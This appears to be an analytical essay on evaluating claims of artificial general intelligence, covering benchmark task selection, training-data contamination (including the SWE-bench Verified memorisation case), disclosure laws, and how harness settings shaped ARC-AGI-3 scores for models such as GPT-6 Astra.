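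All this evidence comes from benchmarks, which people build mainly from tasks they can grade. Epoch AI says that most benchmarks so far cover fairly narrow work, such as fixing bugs, solving mathematics problems and writing reports. One exception is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. Epoch AI is less sure how far progress extends to tasks whose results are harder to check. Comforting a grieving customer or judging when a negotiation has gone far enough, for example, is much harder to score. A correlation among easily graded tasks is therefore weak evidence about tasks that are hard to grade. Chollet, quoted by Yampolskiy, argues that intelligence tests for people have a similar limit, because they contain only tasks that humans can do and the general factor they reveal need not extend beyond those tasks.

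The tasks within a single benchmark may be unrepresentative too. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half aimed to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning without defining them clearly, and only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. About 27% used convenience sampling, meaning that the designers took whatever material was easy to get. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how it would do with harder numbers. These counts describe published research benchmarks, and the tests behind the Astra results may be better or worse.

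### Letting a judge invent the tasks

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of Google Brain, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that has no fixed list of tasks. A judge designs several days of work that a person could do remotely, and gives it to an AI system or a skilled professional. Each has a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

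Ng objects to existing benchmarks mainly because their designers fix the questions in advance, so developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly. A judge who reveals nothing beforehand makes this much harder. The test also combines two views of AGI, because it includes a period of training but grades the resulting work. The candidate must also handle several days of instructions, interruptions and corrections, which most benchmarks leave out.

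In Ng's test, the judge chooses the tasks. A judge who had run a call centre would set different work from one who had edited a newspaper, so a system might pass with one and fail with the other. Judges can also be idiosyncratic. *Universal Intelligence* recounts a Turing test in which a judge mistook a person for a machine because the person knew too much about Shakespeare. Ng avoids the worst of this idiosyncrasy by having judges assess work instead of guessing who is human, but much professional work has no exact standard of quality.

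Passing a test on one job would show very little about how many jobs a system can do. A system that could do 90% of remote jobs as well as a skilled human would have a 90% chance of passing a test on a randomly chosen one. A much narrower system could have the same chance if the judge picked a favourite kind of job and the system happened to suit it. To be 95% confident that a system can do at least 90% of jobs, a tester would need to see it pass 29 randomly chosen ones in a row, because a system that could do any fewer would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Running 29 tests of several days each, with a skilled human for comparison, would be expensive but possible. But the calculation assumes that the tester can choose jobs at random, which requires a list of jobs and a rule for how often to pick each one.

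Like ARC Prize's tests, Ng's test is better at refuting AGI claims than at confirming them, because a judge can refute a claim by finding one ordinary remote job that the system can't learn. Ng would welcome a competition that every system failed, because it would reduce the hype about AGI.

### What would settle the choice

If broad enough performance counts as AGI, testers need to fix a list of tasks and their weights before seeing the results. Hendrycks and colleagues do this with ten equally weighted abilities, although the equal weights are a convention. For paid work, a labour survey could provide a better basis by showing how many people do each job and what they earn. Testers could then choose jobs in proportion to those figures and take tasks from what workers did in the week of the survey. GDPval does part of this, but professionals wrote its tasks for the test.

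A test of learning can't use a published list of tasks, because developers could prepare for them. It needs a stated scope, as Chollet's formula requires, and a rule for producing new tasks within that scope. ARC Prize's designers currently make their own games. If independent teams with different ideas about what people find easy built tests within the same scope, and a system learned all of them as efficiently as people do, its success would be much harder to attribute to one team's choice of tasks.

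Those who think no test can certify AGI expect people to keep disagreeing about which tasks belong on the list. Supporters and critics of an AGI claim could test this by each writing down their weights for the tasks in advance and checking whether the system passes under all of them. Astra's total on the five benchmarks above could be anywhere from 41.4% to 97.6%, depending on the weights, and OpenAI's launch page has no human scores on those tasks to show which totals would be a pass.

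## What the system was trained on

People who agree on which tasks count, and how much each one counts, can still disagree about what a score shows. A system trained for a test may be unable to do much else, and outsiders rarely know what it was trained on.

How misleading the score is depends on what the system saw in training. The training data may contain the exact test items and their answers, or close variants, such as the same problem with different numbers. Or the developer may have generated so many examples of one kind of task that any new item of that kind will resemble something in the training data. In that case, a search for the test items themselves would find nothing.

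### How much a leak can raise a score

Suppose a share c of the items leaked into the training data. The system always solves the leaked items, and it solves a share p of the others. Its observed score s is then

s = c + (1 − c) · p, so p = (s − c) / (1 − c).

If a system answers every leaked test item correctly, an observed score of 80% is compatible with a success rate on unfamiliar items of 80% if nothing leaked, 71% if 30% of the items leaked, and 60% if half did. If 80% leaked, the system may be unable to solve a single unfamiliar item. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a program that ARC Prize deliberately built as an extreme case. It scores 100% on the test's public games by replaying moves that people made, and it can't do anything else. ARC Prize keeps results from the public games off its official leaderboard.

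Leaks can also reverse a ranking, since there is no reason to expect the same share of test items to have leaked into two developers' training data. Suppose one model scores 80% with three in ten items leaked, and another scores 75% with none leaked. If the first model answered every leaked item correctly, it scored only about 71% on the unfamiliar items, which is worse than the second model.

Leaked problems distort scores less when the scores are near the maximum. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. If half of those problems had leaked, Astra would still have solved at least 95% of the rest. For its score on the unleaked problems to be as low as 50%, more than 95% of the problems would have to have leaked, so leakage is a serious concern only if OpenAI could have had nearly all of them.

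Close variants of test items in the training data raise scores less than exact copies do. If a variant raises the chance of solving an item to r, the formula becomes s = c · r + (1 − c) · p. With c = 0.5 and r = 0.9, an observed score of 80% implies a true p of 70%, compared with 60% for exact copies.

The formula doesn't help when generated examples cover the whole kind of task, because there is no separate group of leaked items to subtract. Every item is new, and the score accurately measures how well the system does that kind of task. Inferring that it can do other kinds equally well would be a mistake.

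### Bug fixes that the models remembered

The best-documented leak concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. The model receives a bug report and the unrepaired code, and it passes if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after engineers screened 1,699 candidate tasks, and AI developers soon quoted scores on it at nearly every launch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026 and advised others to stop too.

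One reason was contamination. The projects, the repairs and the release notes are all on the open web. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about every task over 15 turns, looking for details that the questions had not revealed. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected line of code. OpenAI did not estimate what share of the 500 tasks the models remembered, so c remains unknown.

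The other reason was faulty grading. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some hidden tests required details such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that were not in the task description.

Together the two faults make the scores very hard to interpret. About 82 tasks, 16% of the set, are flawed, so a model with no memory of the original repairs should struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled when the parameter was added to Django, the web software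 involved. Those 31 tasks are worth about six points, as much as the six-month rise, although OpenAI does not say that memory explains all 31 solutions.

Remembering Django's release notes makes someone a better Django programmer, so this knowledge has some value. But it makes the score a misleading measure of how well a model repairs code it has never seen.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its probing had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, but it later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Engineers who reviewed the tasks judged 34.1% to be broken, including 9.4% whose tests accepted incomplete repairs. That leaves about a quarter of the benchmark that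 was too strict, too vague or misleading. The best model failed only about a fifth of all tasks, so it apparently passed some of these. It may have guessed well what the tests required, or it may have already known the projects, and the pass rate would be the same in either case.

### Practice on a whole kind of task

Language models receive the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as grids of numbers, while people see each number as a colour, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or the colour code. The model still referred to a magenta pattern on a green target in its reasoning and gave the right number for each colour. ARC Prize concluded that Gemini 3's training had included a good deal of ARC data.

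That seems right, but the colour code is limited evidence. It appears in public ARC material, so Gemini 3 could have learned it without seeing any of the private puzzles that ARC Prize uses for official scores. ARC Prize suspects that developers trained their models on a wide range of similar puzzles, and describes how they could have done it. A model writes new puzzles in the same style and solves them, and a program checks the answers. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process until there are millions of examples. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with both grid tests, whether or not anyone intended it. The colour code is consistent with that, but a model could also have learned it by reading a lot about ARC.

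Better evidence that training on generated puzzles works comes from teams that did it openly. An Nvidia team won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 this way, with a model of only four billion parameters.

Keeping test items private does little to stop developers from preparing for them if they resemble the public ones. ARC Prize therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately unlike the public ones. It also made most of them private, with 110 private games and 25 public ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. These changes make it much harder to prepare by copying the public set, but a developer can still generate thousands of turn-based games of all kinds to train on. ARC Prize says it will discount gains that come from targeting its test, but it can't see what commercial models were trained on, because it tests them by sending them the games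 over the internet and reading their replies.

### What developers disclose

Developers could settle many of these questions by publishing how far their training data overlaps with the tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 points of disclosure and found that none adequately reported this overlap. The average total was 41, down from 58 in 2024, although many of the questions had changed. Training data was one of the topics companies disclosed least about. The table gives the share of available points that selected companies earned for explaining how they acquired their data and for describing properties such as its size, languages and subjects.

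| Company (model) | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 100% | 100% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 33% | 0% |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek-R1) | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI (o3) | 8% | 0% |
| xAI (Grok 3) | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

IBM earned every point for its data but did not disclose the overlap, so a company can be open about its sources without helping anyone interpret its test scores. Secrecy is not evidence of cheating either. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits give developers a strong reason to say little about training data.

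The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they must list the top 10% of the internet domains from which they collected data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they must also give the names of their web crawlers, the period of collection and all large public datasets. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in March 2026 found no summary from any leading developer. The search did find five from other projects, mostly open-source ones, and four of those met the law's standard, so small teams can evidently comply.

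The EU's AI Office could not enforce the duty until August 2, 2026. Later that month it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. California has had a similar law since January. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) uses OpenAI's statement under that law as an example of how vague such disclosures are. The statement lists public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers.

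Even full compliance would not reveal c, because lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for copyright holders and privacy advocates. If a summary named GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source code, a tester would learn only that the SWE-bench repairs might be in the training data, which everyone already assumes. A developer could also truthfully report using synthetic data without revealing that a million of the examples were puzzles in ARC's style. Anyone judging a forecast that limits what the training data may contain, such as one on the forecasting site Metaculus, lacks the same information.

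### Keeping the answers away from the system

Since outsiders can't inspect the training data, testers try to make sure the answers to their questions could not have been in it. They have four main ways of doing this.

Keeping a test private is the most direct way to keep it out of training data, but somebody has to pay for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI withholds. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. In a comment on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI described OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems as "a verbal agreement".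 Science News reported that OpenAI's o3 solved more than a quarter of FrontierMath, but that the company's access to the test may have helped.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by trying several versions of a model on the problems and releasing the one that scores highest. Withholding 50 solutions is a useful safeguard, but a weak one against small leaks. If 30% of the 250 accessible problems had leaked, and a model solved all of those and scored 80% overall, it should score about 71% on 50 withheld problems of equal difficulty. Most observers would attribute that gap to chance, because luck alone often moves a score on so few problems by six points or more. A leak of 50% would usually be visible, because the withheld score would drop to about 60%. Epoch AI has said that OpenAI also commissioned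 even harder problems, but its clarification does not include the terms of access to those.

Testing a model can also make a private test less secret. When ARC Prize tests commercial models on a set of 55 private games, the games pass through the developers' computers. ARC Prize therefore calls this set "semi-private" and keeps another 55 games for its competition.

An easier precaution is to put a canary string, a unique run of characters, in every file of a benchmark so that developers can find the files and remove them from the training data. OpenAI recommends strict use of canary strings. They work only if developers cooperate, and they don't protect a question that somebody copies into a blog post without the string. They could not have protected SWE-bench Verified, because programmers had published the repairs before anyone turned them into a test.

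Testers can also change the names and numbers in the items while trying to keep the difficulty the same. If the model does worse on the new versions, they can estimate the leak from the drop. A fall from 80% to 71%, for example, implies c = 0.3 in the formula above. But the changes may also have made the items harder. The Apple researchers whom Melanie Mitchell cites added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems, which might have lowered models' scores even if they had never seen the originals. An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because a model that has practised on millions of similar problems will do equally well on both versions. It would help if developers published results for each item, but José Hernández-Orallo told Science News that many give only one accuracy figure per benchmark.

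The last option is to write the test after training has ended. The training data then can't contain exact copies, provided the developer gives the right date and does no further training on newer material. ARC-AGI-3 is not such a test for Astra, because its public games came out in March 2026 and Astra's knowledge runs to the end of April. Tests written after training also go out of date quickly, since the next model may be trained on them. Their problems can also be of a familiar kind. Mathematicians write new questions for every olympiad, but contestants prepare with old ones because the styles recur.

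### Training a system only on the past

A stricter approach is to choose a discovery and train a system only on material from before it. In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) adapts this from forecasting, where analysts fit a model to data up to some date and test it on what came later. His example is the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined earlier work by many researchers and needed no laboratory. Testers would give the system the same earlier work, limit every stage of its training to material from before the paper's publication, and see whether it produced something equivalent.

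Demis Hassabis has proposed a more famous version, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). A developer would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The case is well chosen because physicists in 1911 already had special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces, an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, but nobody had yet put them together.

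Success would be very strong evidence of originality, but the test would be hard to run fairly. Scanned copies of old books often include modern introductions and notes, and a few pages about Einstein could spoil the result. The questions could also give away the answer. Hawkins distinguishes between pointing a system at a general field, at a type of problem, and at a specific problem with details of what the solution should include. Asking whether gravity might be the curvature of spacetime would reveal the central idea, while asking what is wrong with physics would not. Failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, and a system might have trained on too little to reason well.

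The experiment would also have to use a system built for the purpose, because Astra's training data included many accounts of general relativity and that knowledge can't be removed. If the historical system succeeded, it would show what a training method can achieve, but supporters of an AGI claim would still have to argue that Astra has the same ability.

### Proofs that nobody had written

An open problem provides the same protection without retraining, because no system's training data contains the answer. The strongest case so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, after guiding Claude's approach to the problem. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification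 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports separate computer checks, which also confirmed a 76,000-line version and an extension of the result to a wider family of functions.

For the proof as a whole, c is zero. Mathematicians had searched for a proof for more than 150 years, so neither an exact copy nor a close variant could have been in the training data. Claude certainly drew on published mathematics, as any mathematician would, but it could not have recited the argument that tied it together, so the proof was new.

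The proof does not show how the ability arose. Mathematics is ideally suited to the kind of practice that ARC Prize suspects models have had on puzzles like its own. A model can write new problems, attempt proofs and have Lean check them, millions of times over, without a human grader. *ARC-AGI-3* sets two conditions for automation, enough knowledge and exact checking, and research mathematics meets both. The proof is therefore consistent with the paper's account, although it shows that the account allows for far more originality than a reader might have expected.

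The proof also does not show breadth. It is one result in one subject, chosen because it succeeded, and a full record would also include the problems on which models had failed. A claim of generality would need comparable evidence from subjects that are harder to grade.

### Whether training history matters in itself

People who judge AGI by performance don't object to practice itself. Burnell and colleagues ask for private tests because a good result is weak evidence of general intelligence if the system has already seen the solutions, or strategies for specific items. This is consistent with judging a system by what it accomplishes, since the performance view treats training history as evidence about whether an ability will extend to new tasks. If testers could establish that directly by giving the system enough new tasks, its training history would no longer matter on this view.

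Training data would matter just as much on the view that intelligence is the ability to learn. Chollet's formula divides how far a system had to generalise by how much knowledge and experience it was given, so it can't be calculated from a test score alone. If a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders can't apply the formula, however many new tasks the model solves.

The two sides agree that leaked answers spoil a test, and they mostly agree about close variants, but they disagree about dense practice. If a developer generated a million graded examples for every existing office job, and a model trained on them did all of those jobs well, defenders of the performance view could reasonably call it AGI. Chollet's supporters would want to see whether the model could learn a job that an employer had just invented. If it learned the job from a week of instructions and corrections, as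 a new employee would, the argument about its training would lose most of its practical importance. If it needed another million examples, people on the performance side would have reason to worry too, because their list of tasks would go out of date whenever the work changed.

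## What counts as the system

Whether an AI system can learn on the job depends partly on whether the harness, the software around the model, counts as part of the system. An employee who learns a job from a week of instructions has to remember on Friday what the manager said on Monday. In ordinary use, the trained numbers inside a language model don't change from one request to the next, so something else, usually the harness, has to store the instructions.

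### What a harness does between two moves

A model receives text, produces text and stops. To play a game of a hundred moves it has to do this at least a hundred times, and each time it has only what the harness supplies. In ARC-AGI-3, the test made of games without instructions, one move goes roughly like this:

1. The game produces a new frame, a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the harness writes it out as text.
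2. The harness puts the frame into a prompt, along with standing instructions and whatever it has kept from earlier moves.
3. The model reasons privately and then writes a reply.
4. The harness looks for an action in the reply. The harness that ARC Prize supplies accepts either ordinary text that names an available action or a structured format containing exactly one.
5. The harness sends the action to the game and keeps some of what has happened for the next prompt.

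The last step matters most, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and each frame has 4,096 cells. When a long game exceeds the limit, the harness can drop the oldest material or replace the earlier record with a summary (developers call this second option compaction). It also has to keep or discard the model's private reasoning, which contains the plans and guesses behind each move.

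Some harnesses do much more. The one in Karten's *Continual Harness* shows the model each frame as both text and a picture, along with an overview of its stored memories, skills and subagents (helpers that can take over part of the work). Before making a move, the model can edit a memory, run a skill or call a subagent.

ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict where patrols would move. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no such tools.

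### Two settings that nearly tripled a score

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it wanted to keep this kind of help out of its official scores. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the official leaderboard would not use a harness. Some software still had to pass the frames to the model, so ARC Prize used a minimal program with a five-sentence prompt. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn.

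The wording of this prompt affected what models did. GPT and Gemini models returned only an action, while other models also wrote out their reasoning in the reply, which gave them notes for the next turn. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a thread from June 1, announced a new prompt that explicitly told models their notes would carry forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43% in May, was presumably one of them, so the new prompt may account for part of the rise from that score to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in July.

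OpenAI was puzzled that Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, did badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its earlier moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, and had to interpret the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, which is only enough for about 42 frames even at one character per cell.

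OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. One retains private reasoning, and the other compacts old material instead of dropping it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

Both of those scores come from the 25 public games, where the settings multiplied the score by 2.9. The official 7.8% comes from the 55 semi-private games, so comparing it with 38.3% overstates the effect of the settings, giving a factor of 4.9. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 earned that on the semi-private games. If the settings had multiplied Sol's semi-private score by 2.9 too, it would have scored about 22%, well below Opus 5.

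That estimate is rough because ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which games are harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's published testing policy describes them as harder. The official results for Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 fit the paper's description. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the others.

### Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

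Since September, ARC Prize has reported results from two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features for managing a long task. For Astra, these features keep its private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compact long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

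| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Points added by the adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
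| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. With effort held equal, the adapter added about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. With the adapter, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on the games it solved in both harnesses.

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. Retained reasoning alone can't easily explain this, since a model that hardly reasons in private has little to retain. The advantage at that setting may have come mostly from a better record of the game. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, perhaps because it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which that harness keeps.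 ARC Prize's results can't confirm either explanation, because they don't separate the adapter's two features. ARC Prize also uses a single run for each score, so chance could account for small differences, such as 98.4% versus 99.9%.

After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra had the adapter and Sol did not, so the gap reflects both a better model and a better harness. The fairer comparison is between Astra's 62.7% without the adapter and Sol's 7.8%, still an eightfold rise in about eight weeks.

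Even that comparison assumes that ARC Prize used the same standard harness in July and September. ARC Prize changed the prompt in June, before it tested Sol, so that change doesn't affect the comparison. In September, ARC Prize described a harness that kept a model's notes but not its private reasoning, which matches OpenAI's description from July. The two scores appear comparable, although small changes to the code could have gone unnoticed.

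Later scores need the same care. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of models by date, gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, which comes from the official harness in July, and GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches Astra's result with the adapter. A reader who compared the two scores would be making the comparison that Constantin criticises.

The same table lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November, and Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached this score with the provider adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon follows at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The harness can change which model ranks higher. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by two points in the *Results* table, but in the standard harness Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, more than 18 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

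### Help written for the test

Retaining a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games. A harness can also contain strategies devised by people, and ARC Prize objects to those much more strongly. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to use. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, up from 0% without it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

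The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes this as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper likewise concludes that such harnesses do not carry over from games their builders have seen to games they haven't. The details don't clearly support that conclusion, because the researchers built their harnesses around ls20, ft09 and vc33, not TR87. If TR87 was also new to the Duke team, the harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. The result would then show that such harnesses are unreliable, but not that they work only on familiar games.

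The experiment better supports another of the paper's conclusions, that Opus 4.6's earlier score of 0% on TR87 did not come from an inability to use the interface. The model nearly completed the game once it had suitable help, so it could evidently read the grids and send valid moves.

The way a harness presents a game can still make a large difference. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of ls20 in several forms. Given the grid as numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. Given a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions. It needed 12 when it also had a written breakdown of the scene, and 6 when it could write code as well. People need about 10. Banwait ran a single trial, so the exact figures mean little, but luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

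On a harder level, Banwait gave the model a briefing that explained what each object was and how the game worked. The model then solved the level in 6 actions, after using up its whole allowance without the briefing. A briefing can help show where a model gets stuck, but it would invalidate an official test because whoever wrote it had already done the learning that ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure.

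Chollet distinguished between these kinds of help when he responded to OpenAI's July results. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that people had built to solve the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to all users of the developer's API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model. Testers would also have to report the settings and the cost.

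Chollet's formula for intelligence supports this distinction because it lowers a system's score for prior knowledge. A hand-written strategy may contain most of the solution to an unfamiliar game, while a feature that lets ChatGPT continue a long conversation contains almost none of it.

The adapter seems to be permitted, since OpenAI uses the same features in its own products. Live Science reports the criticism that rival developers can't use it. That is a reasonable concern when comparing companies, and Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates a parity problem. But rivals' lack of access doesn't affect whether Astra solved the games.

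The line is hard to enforce. A developer could tune a general setting to raise ARC-AGI-3 scores, and outsiders would see only a feature that was open to everyone. A harness can also become part of a model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Researchers first added it to GPT-3 from outside, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. ARC Prize's original rule couldn't isolate a bare model either, because, as the paper acknowledges, a commercial model may use tools behind its API, where testers can't see them.

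ARC Prize lets people publish results from other harnesses separately. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* requires these systems to be general-purpose and reproducible, but developers report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores, which ARC Prize seldom checks.

### Whether a harness is like a memory or a calculator

Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system partly because its parts are hard to separate. They also point out that developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and that a model without its usual parts would be a poor guide to how the product performs. The human brain, they add, also has modules with different but connected functions.

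OpenAI similarly argues that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation, because the settings, harness and prompt also affect the score. Its models learn during training to work with their earlier reasoning available, so they face unfamiliar conditions when a harness discards it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, since the settings it recommends for comparing models are the ones that raised Sol's score, but its experiment still shows that the settings matter.

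Burnell and colleagues worry that a better harness would count as intelligence, like a calculator in a person's hand. They also point out that tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches. They don't offer a general solution, but they would consider each test separately and, at the very least, give people the same tools as the AI.

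In ARC-AGI-3, that rule favours the adapter over the standard harness. The human players could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, whereas the standard harness erases Astra's reasoning after every move and leaves it with a few notes. ARC Prize's own policy is to test people and machines by the same procedure as far as possible. Retained reasoning gives Astra something the human players already had, so it is closer to a memory than to a calculator. The code that Astra could run in PRO-LONG is much more like a calculator, because the players had nothing equivalent.

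ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the standard harness. The harness gives models from every company the same interface and all the information they need to solve the games, and it lets each model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed under these conditions. That seems plausible, since an intelligent person with a poor memory might still play well with a good notebook, and Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% using notes. But a model that learns quickly when it can remember its own reasoning could still score low in this harness because it takes poor notes.

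The 99.9% score is therefore more useful to an employer who wants to know what OpenAI's product can do, and the 62.7% score is more useful to someone who wants to know how well Astra manages its own notes. Neither score measures the model alone, because no model can play the games without a harness.

### Teams, human guidance and pooled results

A system may also contain several models. Burnell and colleagues mention systems that call other AI systems, and Karten's harness does this with subagents. Their argument for testing the whole system also allows testing a team, as long as the claim is about the team, since one agent might not be able to do the same work alone.

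Teams can gain a great deal by making more attempts. If an agent solves a problem in 30% of attempts, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one success, because 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. In practice the gain would be smaller, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The team also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. A computer can check every attempt at a proof written in Lean, but a lawyer might have to read all ten drafts of a legal brief and choose one, and the lawyer's judgment would then be part of the system.

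Human guidance raises the same difficulty. Levent Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is just as valid as if Claude had worked alone, but it is evidence of what Alpöge and Claude could do together, and it doesn't show how much of the guidance Claude needed. Researchers could give the same guidance to an older model, whose failure would show that the guidance was not enough by itself. They could also give Claude the problem without guidance to see if it succeeded anyway, which would show that the guidance was not necessary.

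People who argue that AGI has arrived sometimes pool the achievements of different systems. Astra solved nearly all the games in ARC-AGI-3 and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but these results don't show that any one system can do both. Suppose one system scores 95 on mathematics and 40 on office work, another scores 40 and 95, and the median person scores 70 on each. Both systems average 67.5, which is below the person's 70. Pooling their better scores gives an average of 95, which neither system achieved.

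The pooled score would become legitimate if someone built a program that sent each task to the right system, because testers could then examine the combination as a single system. They would need to check that the program could choose correctly without seeing the results first, since choosing the better answer afterwards made the pooled score misleading.

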